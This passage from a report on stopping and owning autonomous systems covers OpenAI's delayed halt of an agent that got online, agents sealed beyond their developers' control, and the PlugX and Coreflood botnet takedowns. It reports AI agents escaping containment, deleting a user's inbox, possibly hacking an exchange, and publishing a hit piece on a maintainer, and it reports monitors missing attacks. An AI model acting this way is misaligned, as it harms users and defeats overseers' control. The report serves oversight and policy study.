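Exchanges have a similar problem. They can remove an order that nobody has yet accepted, but an executed trade has another investor on the other side, who may have sold the shares on within seconds. American exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices, but not unwanted trades at ordinary prices, and Knight's basic error was to trade far too much. After any cancellations, Knight still had billions of dollars of positions to unwind. Reversing more of the trades would also have taken money from people who had done nothing wrong. The SEC found that Knight's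 trading had given some other investors worse prices and others better ones.

### A slower stop at OpenAI

AI companies now face the same problem with their own agents. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training reached the public internet without permission. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timeline from the company's incident report:

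| Minutes after the agent's first successful outside query | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 | A monitoring alert fires |
| About 15 | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| About 162 | Staff end the training run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives nearly the same times. Detection took about 7 percent of the total, so even immediate detection would have shortened the incident by only 12 minutes. Neither account divides the remaining two and a half hours into time spent deciding and time spent acting, which makes it hard to tell whether people hesitated, didn't realise that the automatic stop had failed, or had trouble ending the run.

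Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), published ten days before the incident, reports that OpenAI staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This default is sensible because stopping a system causes immediate and obvious disruption, while the harm from letting it run is uncertain, so people who are unsure will tend to wait. Knight's staff had no such default, and disconnecting their router would have interrupted about one percent of all American share trading. If OpenAI's rule applied to this alert, the pause was due about 42 minutes after the first query, but the run continued for another two hours.

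The long delay seems to have done little damage because the agent was causing harm slowly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent was working on an information-search task and sent queries to a public chatbot. At Knight's average rate of loss, 162 minutes would have cost about $1.7 billion. Kahn cautions that knowledge of what happened is limited, adding that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

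OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. This was its second such pause in less than three months. The first followed its agents' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company had the authority and the means to stop its systems, but on 20 September it used them too slowly.

Detection can also fail, and then the formula gives no useful answer because the time to detect has no upper limit. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, through its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. An owner facing one of those 20 might have an excellent off switch but not know to use it.

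### Stopping ordinary agents

When Summer Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop OpenClaw, nearly all of the delay was in acting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had deleted a large part of her inbox by the time she killed the processes on the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. In either case, the harm was limited by the number of emails in the inbox.

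Goldman also reports that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. The test didn't reveal what would happen in the larger, real inbox. It would have been more useful if Yue had also started a harmless task and tried to halt it from the phone.

Two-thirds of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index had a documented way to stop them, but Staufer and colleagues did not measure how long a stop takes. With five of the 30 agents in the index, including the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, a user can't easily intervene between giving an instruction and seeing the result. Another six, all business platforms, can start work when an email arrives or a database changes and carry out the task with no person involved, so a problem may begin when nobody is at work to detect it.

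Some products avoid part of the problem by requiring confirmation before certain actions. Staufer and colleagues found that three agents for programmers require it before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents require it for high-risk steps such as payments. Like the checks in the market access rule, a confirmation comes before the action, so nobody has to react faster than the software. It works only if the program around the model enforces it, and nothing enforced Yue's instruction to confirm before acting, which was only text in the conversation.

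Companies also sell tools for stopping agents faster. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, as letting an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and as blocking the credentials the agent needs. With a tool like this, the distributor's supervisor could stop the agent that buys pans without stopping the one that schedules deliveries, but would still have to notice the orders first. If the program that places the orders enforced a limit of two pallets a night, it would block the third pallet before anyone had opened the inbox.

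## Smart contracts that their makers can no longer change

Any buyer with the right login could lift the limit of two pallets a night. Programmers who want a rule that nobody can lift, including themselves, can put the program on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers keep synchronized. They can then no longer correct the program either. Knight's staff could have disconnected their router at any moment, but some programs on a blockchain cannot be disconnected. These programs are the hardest test of the second premise, that someone is able to stop the system.

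### How a smart contract runs

Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, has two kinds of account, which Judge Don Willett (2024) describes in *Van Loon v. TREA*, the Treasury case mentioned earlier. Anyone with the private key can spend from an ordinary account. The other kind is a smart contract, a program with a public address. Anyone can send it a transaction with a fee, known as gas, and the program then runs as written. Willett's example is a simple vendor program that assigns a digital asset to a buyer once the payment arrives. Computers across the network all check each step, so the program keeps running even if a hundred of them are switched off.

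A smart contract does nothing between transactions, so unlike Knight's router, it can't keep acting by itself. The harm it does depends on how often people call it and what they use it for.

A developer who expects to make mistakes can keep an administrator key and include functions that only its holder can use, such as pausing withdrawals or changing a fee. An upgrade path also lets the administrator replace the code that users reach. Users send their transactions to a fixed address, where a small program passes each one to a second contract that processes it, and the administrator can choose a different second contract. The old code stays on the blockchain, but people who use the fixed address no longer reach it.

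Willett calls a smart contract mutable when a person or group manages it and can change it. The developers can make it immutable by giving up every power to manage or change it. After that, nobody can reclaim control.

While an administrator key exists, the second premise holds, and the third depends on who has the key. Suppose the distributor moved its two-pallet limit to a smart contract, and the contractor who wrote the code kept the key. The distributor might own whatever can be owned, but the contractor could raise the limit to two thousand pallets. The distributor could instead require signatures from three of five named managers for any change. That would make theft and poor decisions harder, but an emergency change would have to wait until three managers had signed.

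### When only the whole network can act

The people who operate a network's computers can still override a contract that has no key, because they choose which software those computers run. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) gives the example of The DAO, a contract on Ethereum that went wrong in 2016. Halting it required a contested "hard fork" of the entire network. In a hard fork, operators switch to new software that is incompatible with the old, and the new rules can treat a particular contract or balance differently. Operators who object can keep running the old version, so a fork can leave two networks that share the same history up to the split.

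Owning anything in The DAO gave no one the power to order the fork. The fork's supporters had to persuade a large number of strangers, many of whom used Ethereum because its record was supposed to be permanent. A fork also affects everyone on the network, so a distributor with a faulty ordering contract could hardly expect thousands of operators to rewrite the rules to correct an order for steel pans.

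Immutability can also leave owners unable to start something. Suppose the distributor keeps its spare cash in a wallet contract with no administrator, and the wallet relies on a second, shared contract for the code that makes payments. If somebody disables the shared contract, the blockchain still records the money at the distributor's address and nobody disputes who owns it, but nobody can pay it out. Yuen, whose bitcoin moved without his consent, is better off, because somebody presumably has the key to his coins and a court can put pressure on that person. With the locked wallet, a court has nobody to put pressure on unless it can compel the whole network to act.

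### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers, who included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put it on Ethereum in 2019. To move 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) privately, a user sends it to a pool contract that accepts only deposits of that size, and gets a secret password in return. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different account. The public record shows the deposit and the withdrawal, but nothing connects them as long as enough other people are using the same pool.

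At first, the developers could update the pools. In 2020, they removed that ability through what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 users took part. At least 20 contracts, including the pools, became permanently immutable. This removed the risk to users that the developers would rewrite the code that released their money. The developers then announced an organisation whose members vote with a token called TORN. The members can decide on new projects and some optional features, but even a unanimous vote could not close a pool.

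People had legitimate reasons to use the mixer. Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs, used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without exposing himself to Russian hackers. Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the Treasury alleged people had also laundered over $7 billion through it, including more than $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

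On 8 August 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office added Tornado Cash to its blacklist. The entry covered the website, an address for donations and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of them immutable. Three months later, the office replaced that entry with a new designation listing 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could no longer lawfully deal with any of these, and the office told those with money in the pools to apply for a licence to withdraw it.

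The pools kept working as before. The sanctions restrained people inclined to obey American law, but the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their deposits. Willett also points out that anyone can send cryptocurrency through the mixer to someone who hasn't asked for it, so a law-abiding person might become liable because of a stranger's transfer.

### The court's argument

Six users sued. They lost in a federal district court in Texas and won on appeal in November 2024. The statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The appeal court, with Willett writing, reasoned as follows:

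1. Property is something that a person can own.
2. Ownership requires at least some dominion over the thing, and the ability to exclude other people is an essential part of that.
3. Nobody can exclude anyone from the immutable pools.
4. Nobody can own the pools, therefore, and the Treasury can't block them as property.

Willett took the first two steps from dictionaries, earlier cases and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. The third came from the 2020 ceremony. The Treasury's own, wider definition of property covers contracts and services "of any nature", but Willett thought even these had to be ownable. He added that a contract needs two parties, and that a pool has nobody on the other side, "just software code". In his view, a service involves human effort, and the pools are tools people use to provide one.

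The district court, by contrast, had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin even when its owner is asleep. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can restock, unplug or destroy it, and that Tornado Cash could do none of these things to a pool. The district court had also held that the organisation had an interest in the contracts because it profited from them. Willett found that the fees came from elsewhere. The pools pay their creators nothing. Many users pay a middleman called a relayer to cover the gas fee on a withdrawal, and a separate, mutable contract that registers relayers passes some of the relayers' fees to TORN holders who have signed up to vote.

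The second step is the most open to attack, because "exclude" can refer to a legal right or to a practical power. The authorities Willett cites mostly treat the *right* to exclude others as the mark of property, but he finds the *power* to exclude missing. A novelist can't physically prevent anyone from photocopying a novel but still owns the copyright, because a court will act against anyone who copies it unlawfully. The Treasury compared the pools to patents and copyrights, and Willett answered that somebody owns the rights those confer, while nobody has comparable rights in the pools. That may well be true, but then the pools lack an owner because nobody has a claim to them, not because nobody can switch them off. The developers gave up both their claim and their ability to switch the pools off at the same time in 2020, so the court didn't need to separate the two.

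The court asked whether anyone could exclude others, so under its test an owner's own lack of power isn't enough to defeat ownership. Yuen can't exclude whoever has his stolen coins, but that person can exclude others. The locked wallet is a harder case because the code shuts everyone out, including the distributor. It would be strange if the distributor stopped owning its savings when a stranger disabled some shared code, but it isn't clear what the court's test implies there.

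The claim that nobody can control the pools is also true only if one sets aside a fork, in which Ethereum's operators could, in principle, agree to run software that refuses all dealings with the pools. Willett doesn't discuss this possibility. It probably wouldn't have rescued the Treasury's case, since a chance of persuading thousands of strangers isn't the kind of dominion an owner has over a vending machine.

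Under the ruling, developers can put code beyond this statute by permanently giving up their ability to change it. Willett accepted that there were "real-world downsides" and said that fixing them was a job for Congress.

The court said much less about contracts with an administrator. Willett noted that developers could disconnect a mutable contract if they chose to comply with sanctions. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC’s Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) concludes that such contracts may count as property because somebody could own or control them, although the court left the point open. On that reading, the administrator key would mean that the contract could be owned, but would not determine who owns it. If the distributor's contractor kept the key in breach of their agreement, a court could still decide that the smart contract belonged to the distributor and order the contractor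 to hand over the key.

The court also declined to decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction. Levin and colleagues noted a similar case pending in another appeals court, which might have ruled the other way. In December, the law firm Bracewell (2024) expected some in Congress to try to extend the sanctions power to immutable contracts.

None of this protected the developers. Dutch authorities had arrested Pertsev in August 2022 on money-laundering charges, and American prosecutors had announced similar charges against Storm and Semenov a year later. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC’s Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the ruling left the Justice Department's power to investigate and prosecute largely untouched. Prosecutors can deter future developers, and a court can order a developer to take down a website. But imprisoning a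 developer would not stop a pool, because the developer has no control over it.

The parts around the pools are easier to influence. Relayers are third parties that can change their own contracts. A user without a relayer has to pay the gas fee from the account that receives the withdrawal, and putting money there beforehand may reveal whose account it is. Pressure on relayers could therefore make the mixer worse at hiding money, even though nobody could close it.

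### AI agents that hold their own keys

Most AI agents differ from a Tornado Cash pool because, as Xu (2026) complains in *The Agent Economy*, everything they do depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Some developers have set out to remove that dependence. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying agents designed this way and found that the main motive was trust. People who put money into an agent's token worry that the developer will sell their own tokens and disappear. One interviewee said they trust the agent because it holds the private keys itself and so "it won't be dumped".

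Developers use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor, to give an agent sole control of a key. The agent's program generates the key there, and the hardware is designed so that neither the developer nor the machine's owner can read the key or alter the running program. The processor can also issue a proof of which code it is running, so outsiders can check the code without trusting the developer. One interviewee, who works for a company that sells decentralised computing, said this was the only workable method because "you cannot run AI agents on blockchain". The pools run on every computer in the network at once, whereas an agent of this kind runs on a particular machine that somebody owns.

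Several experiments have removed developers' control in this way or a similar one. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites an agent called tee_hee_he, whose credentials for an X account and an Ethereum wallet were created in an Intel enclave and stayed there. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but the design included a timed release so that people could recover the credentials. Giving up control temporarily in this way is much safer than giving it up permanently.

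The chatbot Truth Terminal is a more famous but less clear-cut case. Hu and colleagues describe it as managing its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet from June 2024. It asked for and got $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, later considered setting up a charitable trust to hold its assets, with a board of trustees to guide it. That plan would make little sense unless somebody could move the assets into the trust, so Truth Terminal may not have had exclusive control of its money.

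The best-documented case is Spore.fun, launched in December 2024 by a team at Phala Network, which provides sealed computing. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months and interviewed its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued a token on the Solana blockchain, promoted it on X and paid for its own computing out of the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could launch offspring with slightly altered settings. If it did not reach that target within a set time, such as 14 days, the rules required the agent to destroy itself. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By May 2025, all 13 were gone, and the original had about $114,000 in its wallet.

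A developer told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch: the server stops running an agent if the value of its token falls for two weeks. Because this switch responds to popularity rather than harm, it would not stop an agent that was defrauding people while its token held its value, and it would shut down a harmless agent that had lost people's interest.

Sealing the keys took away the developers' ability to correct an agent's mistakes but did not stop outsiders from causing them. Everything an agent read went into its memory and affected what it did next. The same developer described how outsiders flooded an agent's feed on X with messages about "Betty's token" until it acted as if the token were its own.

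### What a sealed agent still depends on

The table sorts these systems by who could stop them. The second row is based on *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), which describes an artificial-life program that its makers ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022. The program copies itself and consists entirely of smart contracts, so there is no outside computer to switch off.

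| System | What its makers gave up | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash's pools | Any way to change or remove the code | The network's operators, acting together |
| An agent made entirely of immutable contracts | The same | The network's operators; whoever pays its fees |
| tee_hee_he | Its credentials, until a timed release | The host |
| Spore.fun's agents | Their keys | The host, including through the automatic rule |

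Hu and colleagues write that the deployer of a sealed agent cannot shut it down, and their comparison of agent types lists "No by Default" for a kill switch. Their interviews suggest this claim is too strong. One developer told them that an agent with all its logic in contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the network, but that most of today's agents fail once somebody cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services. Another said that his team hadn't launched an agent's coin but did control whether the agent ran, and so expected to be legally responsible for it.

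Turning off the host machine is the most dependable way to stop an agent. A sealed enclave prevents the machine's owner from reading the agent's key, but not from turning the machine off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents that earn the money they run on. Such an agent still depends on a particular host or on an account that requires someone's identity, and shutting down its only running copy disables it however much money it has. For example, the original Spore.fun agent's $114,000 would not have kept it running if its host had been turned off.

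Switching off one machine may not stop the agent, though. Hu and Rong describe networks where anyone can rent out computing power for cryptocurrency, and where an agent could move from one provider to another. If a copy of the agent and its key exists elsewhere, it can resume. If no copy exists, the money in its wallet may be stuck for good, as in the locked wallet problem. One interviewee said it was technically very difficult to prove that an agent had been shut down irreversibly.

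A developer who stops paying an agent's bills only pauses it. Qu and colleagues calculate that an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, outside tools, rented computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In April 2026, they found only limited evidence that agents could do this for long. But Hu and Fangting point out that an agent that can't pay is only frozen, and anyone who sends it money can restart it, even decades later.

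The company that supplies an agent's model can stop the agent at once by closing its account, but this works less well if the agent has no account. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) reports that services such as Venice.ai already sell access to downloadable models for cryptocurrency without asking customers to register. Someone still operates the machines that run such a service, but that operator may not know which anonymous customer is the agent.

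An agent can act quickly and make payments without holding its own keys. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services that keep the key in sealed hardware, so that the agent can only request a signature. The signer checks each request against a set of rules, which the operator can change faster than an organisation could hold a vote on a blockchain. *AESP* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which the human owner can freeze any agent at any time. The distributor would have good reason to choose one of these arrangements for buying pans. A developer whose investors are paying for a promise that nobody can interfere with the agent would have trouble selling them one that its owner can freeze.

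## Botnets and AI agents whose operators have gone

A developer who seals an agent's keys gives up control deliberately. Operators can also lose control unintentionally, when they forget about a server, change jobs or die while the software keeps running. An orphaned system, whose operator has left or is unknown, is a problem for the third premise, that the owner can stop the system or make someone else stop it. The off switch may work, and a judge may be willing to order its use, but nobody knows whom to name in the order.

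### Lost, abandoned and untraceable systems

Suppose a cloud company finds the distributor's purchasing agent running on an account that nobody has logged into for a year. If the distributor moved the agent there by mistake and wants it back, the agent is lost, but the distributor still owns it. If the distributor bought a better agent and left this one running because it no longer wanted it, the distributor has probably abandoned the agent, and an owner who abandons a thing gives up title to it. Calling an agent "untraceable" means only that other people can't identify its owner. A supplier that receives anonymous orders for steel pans can't tell whether the agent's owner has lost it, has abandoned it, or is still using it.

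American law also distinguishes lost property from mislaid property, which Fagan illustrates with a twenty-dollar bill in a restaurant. If the bill is on the floor, it is lost, and a customer who finds it can normally keep it. If it is in a wallet, the law usually treats it as mislaid, so the restaurant's owner looks after it and may eventually get to keep it. In 1995 an Iowa court applied this distinction to money hidden in an aeroplane's wing and ruled against the finder. Courts generally want evidence that an owner meant to give up property before they treat it as abandoned.

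Such evidence is hard to find for software, because a program runs the same way whether its owner has abandoned it or is only away. Continued payment of the hosting bill suggests that the owner still wants the program, but a company card can be charged for years after everyone has forgotten why. Fagan thinks an untraceable agent is lost rather than mislaid, because its creator can't go back for it the way a customer can go back for a wallet left behind. He expects the law to treat an agent that takes too long to recover like an escaped wild animal, which belongs to whoever catches it next.

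### PlugX

A botnet is a group of infected computers controlled through a server run by someone other than the computers' owners. The computers belong to households, companies and government offices, and the malware's author might in theory own the copyright in it. But whoever controls the command server decides what the infected computers do, and that person need not own the computers or have written the malware. The address of the PlugX command server sold for $7.

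PlugX is a program for controlling other people's Windows computers remotely. The Hacker News (2024) reports that hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008, and that several groups shared the tool for building new versions. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes a version from 2020 that spreads on USB drives. An infected drive shows the user a shortcut. Opening it installs the malware and displays the user's own files from a hidden folder, so nothing seems wrong. The malware copies itself to any other drive that someone plugs in, contacts a single internet address written into its code, and waits for commands.

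In September 2023, Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security firm Sekoia noticed that nothing was answering at that address, and Sekoia acquired it. On 21 September they put their own server there, and it received about 1,000 requests a second. Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries contacted it, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. Nobody knows how many computers that represents, because an office may have fifty computers behind one address, while a laptop may use dozens of addresses in six months.

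It isn't clear whether the operators had abandoned the address or lost it by accident, but they were still carrying out attacks. The FBI attributes this version to a group called Mustang Panda, which it says was attacking European shipping companies in 2024. SecurityWeek described the botnet as active although its operators no longer controlled it.

Sekoia could now command the botnet, because the malware had no reliable way to check who was sending it commands. Part of the encryption key was in the program, which the researchers had, and the server supplied the rest. Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone "taking the ownership of this server" could use the supposedly dead botnet for new attacks. By "ownership" they meant what this report calls possession. Sekoia could command the botnet without holding title to the infected computers or the malware.

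The researchers found two ways to clean a computer. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the server could send in a single short reply that worked on every infected computer, but this did not clean infected USB drives. The other method took six replies and installed a small program that also cleaned any infected drive plugged in at the time. Aimé and Meslay called that method "very intrusive" because it moved a stranger's files around and deleted the ones PlugX had collected.

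Sekoia didn't use either method on its own authority. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that the researchers worried about the legal problems of a mass clean-up, which only law enforcement agencies such as the FBI had attempted before. Their worry was reasonable, because American law, for example, makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer by sending it a command without authorisation, and counts any impairment to a program's integrity as damage. Read literally, that could cover deleting malware from somebody else's computer, even if the owner would welcome it.

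Instead, Sekoia offered each country's authorities the chance to clean the computers there, which Aimé and Meslay call "sovereign disinfection". A computer can appear to be in the wrong country if it connects through a satellite provider or a private network, so the authorities had to list the networks they wanted cleaned. Sekoia's server would then send the deletion command to any computer on those networks that contacted it. French prosecutors started their operation in July 2024.

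Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infected networks, 22 were interested in cleaning them, and ten did so. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 payloads to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly eleven each, perhaps because many computers shared an address or were reinfected from a USB drive. The number of addresses reached was only about 6 percent of the number that had been contacting the server on a typical day. In a December 2024 report that The Hacker News quotes, Sekoia called this unsurprising, since the participating countries weren't the most infected ones and some had put forward only certain networks. Sekoia had the technical means to stop the malware in every country, but in most of them nobody with legal authority asked it to.

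### The American warrants

By August 2024, the FBI was working with a French police agency that had access to the server. The agents relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches outside the judge's district if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. Without that rule, the FBI might have needed a separate warrant in every district where someone had plugged in an infected drive.

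An FBI agent explained the procedure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which sought the ninth and last warrant in December 2024. When an infected computer made contact, the server requested its internet address, which showed roughly where the computer was. If it was in the United States, the server sent the self-delete command. The malware then removed its files, the settings that launched it when the computer started, and finally itself. The FBI had tested the command and found that it didn't affect legitimate files. The application did not cover reading or copying the computers' contents.

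Nobody asked the computers' owners for consent, and most of them didn't know about the infection. The FBI wanted to delay telling them until 11 January 2025, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware. It then planned to send notices through internet providers, since it knew the victims mainly by their IP addresses. The owners had legal title to the computers, possessed them and could switch them off, but they couldn't use that power against a program they hadn't noticed.

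The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* announced in January 2025 that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, though some computers would have used more than one address. In December the FBI still believed many American computers were infected. The command couldn't reach computers that were offline or USB drives that weren't plugged in.

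### Coreflood

An American court had approved a more cautious version of this operation in April 2011. Coreflood was a botnet that recorded what people typed and stole their banking passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, put the number of infected computers at more than 2 million. The government didn't know who ran the botnet, so it sued 13 unidentified "John Doe" defendants and emailed the court papers to their last known addresses. None appeared in court.

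Krebs on Security (2011) reports that the court let the government seize 29 domain names that the operators used to control the Coreflood botnet. The FBI then ran a substitute server, which sent Coreflood a stop command whenever an infected computer in the United States made contact. Coreflood started again each time the computer restarted, so the server had to resend the command. Prosecutors cited this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) as a reason to extend the court's order. The judge agreed, and the resulting injunction authorised the FBI and the Marshals Service to keep using the substitute server, according to the department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*.

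The temporary stop helped the victims. After the FBI told one hospital network about a Coreflood infection, a preliminary investigation found the malware on about 2,000 of the network's 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could repair the computers without also having to stop them from leaking data.

The government planned to delete Coreflood only from the computers of victims who agreed in writing. Krebs on Security (2011) later reported that it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 organisations and other identifiable victims, all of whom had consented. The FBI deleted PlugX under search warrants, without asking the victims for consent.

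| | Coreflood, 2011 | PlugX in the United States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the commands | Civil restraining order, then an injunction | Nine criminal search and seizure warrants |
| Who had the server | The FBI | French police |
| What the FBI could do without the owner's consent | Stop the malware until the next restart | Delete the malware |
| Where the commands went | Computers in the United States | Computers in the United States |
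| Reported result | Daily contacts from American computers fell by nearly 90 percent in about ten days | Malware deleted from about 4,258 computers and networks |

The Coreflood figure overstates the effect of the stop commands. Contacts from foreign computers, which received no stop commands, fell by more than 75 percent over the same days. Prosecutors explained the overall decline by saying that Coreflood could no longer update itself to avoid antivirus programs and that the FBI and internet providers were telling victims about the infection. Taking the servers away from the operators therefore seems to have greatly reduced contacts even from computers that received no stop commands.

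American authorities have used both methods again. According to a later U.S. Department of Justice court filing, judges also allowed them to use substitute servers against the botnets GameOver Zeus and Dridex. In 2021 the department applied for a warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) to remove hackers' tools from privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021).

Both botnets were international, but the American orders covered only computers in the United States, so the courts could do little for victims abroad. In the Coreflood case, the FBI gave foreign authorities the addresses of infected computers in their countries, and Estonia seized several older servers at America's request.

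### An agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a small code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) reports that the account appeared to belong to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's email. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his earlier contributions for evidence of hypocrisy. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the agent as being "of unknown ownership". It stayed active on GitHub while nobody took responsibility for it.

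The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, and had switched between AI models from several companies. They apologised to Shambaugh and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication.

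If that account is true, the agent was never lost or abandoned. Its operator could presumably have shut down the virtual machine at any time, so the third premise may have held throughout. But Shambaugh had no way of finding the operator, and even after the operator apologized, he couldn't name them in a lawsuit. A model company might not have stopped the agent by closing the operator's account, because the operator could have switched to another company's model.

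### Giving agents an identity

One response is to require agents to identify the person behind them. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold responsible. This might be because the owner sets it free, dies, lives in a country like North Korea, or is a shell company with no money. An agent might also launch others, which launch more, until the newest ones have little meaningful connection to the original owner.

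Pearson describes a system in which each agent would be registered to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent would sign a request with its private key, and a website or bank could check the signature against the public key on the register. But an agent could withhold its credentials, so companies would also need to refuse any agent that didn't show them. Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at the Mercatus Center, borrows a rule from maritime law, under which a ship that belongs to no country is a "stateless vessel" and can face enforcement for that reason alone. An unregistered agent would likewise be presumed unlawful, and providers could turn it away. Pearson suggests starting with companies that rent out computing power, since no agent can run without it.

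A register that listed only names would help in a case like Shambaugh's, where the operator was available and apparently willing to apologise. It would help less if the operator had died or lost the password. Rajagopalan's rule avoids this problem because a provider can refuse an unregistered agent without finding its owner.

Registration also has a technical problem, because an agent's operator can change the model, the instructions or the stored memories while keeping the same key. The key therefore identifies an account, and the software using it may have changed completely since registration. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib would attach the key to a special corporation, but Pearson points out that they assume an identifiable human owner, which an untethered agent lacks.

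Pearson also concedes that some providers would ignore the rules, that people can run agents on their own hardware, and that criminals steal credentials. Registration would mostly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". The Matplotlib agent's operator might well have registered it, but Mustang Panda would not have registered PlugX.

### Fagan's rules for finding an owner

Fagan's proposal starts after identification has failed or become disputed. He wants every autonomous agent to have an owner who will look after it, pay tax on its earnings and compensate people it harms. His rules come to this:

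1. If people can trace the agent to a creator, the creator owns it.
2. If they can't, but the agent is on a server that only one firm or person uses, that firm or person owns it.
3. If they can't, and the agent is on a public cloud, it belongs to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody.
4. If capturing the agent would cost more than it is worth, a government or charity offers a bounty.

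The first two rules rest on accession, the doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected with it. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest belongs to the owner of the money that earned it.

Fagan uses accession to answer a problem that the economist Tyler Cowen raised in a 2023 Bloomberg column. Agents can create other agents without human instructions. Cowen suggested that nobody would own these new agents, because the first agent's owner never asked for them. He thought this would hurt tax collection, because people could build an agent to work for them, renounce it, and enjoy the results tax-free. Human workers and taxed agents would then compete at a disadvantage.

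Fagan imagines a company whose agent looks for gaps between existing patents. Told to make a profit, the agent secretly creates a second agent, which uses the unfiled inventions to sell medical software. Fagan would give the second agent and its earnings to the company, because companies would invest less in building agents if they couldn't keep what those agents' creations earned. He also thinks the company contributed more than the first agent did, because that agent wouldn't exist without the company.

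He admits the comparison with calves is loose. A calf needs its mother, whereas a new agent can run on the other side of the world and do unrelated work. He even quotes a passage from David Hume that might favour the agent, because it lists a "separate and independent" existence among the things that can make one part of a combined object more important than another. His economic argument is better than the analogies and is a good answer to Cowen's question about who should receive the income and pay the tax.

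Legal ownership doesn't by itself stop the second agent, however. Fagan writes that once the company learns about the offspring, it can "simply take control" if it has access to the code. But a company could easily own an agent it has never heard of, on a server it can't log into. The distributor would be in the same position if its purchasing agent launched a second buyer on a rented machine and didn't record the password.

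If an untraceable agent is running on a public cloud, Fagan would give title to whoever first gains decrypted access to it, rather than to the cloud company. Amazon, for example, has done nothing to attract the agent except sell server space, and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Competition to capture the agent should find it an owner quickly, and decrypted access is easy to verify. The new owner can then sell the agent to someone who has a better use for it.

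### What a new title would add

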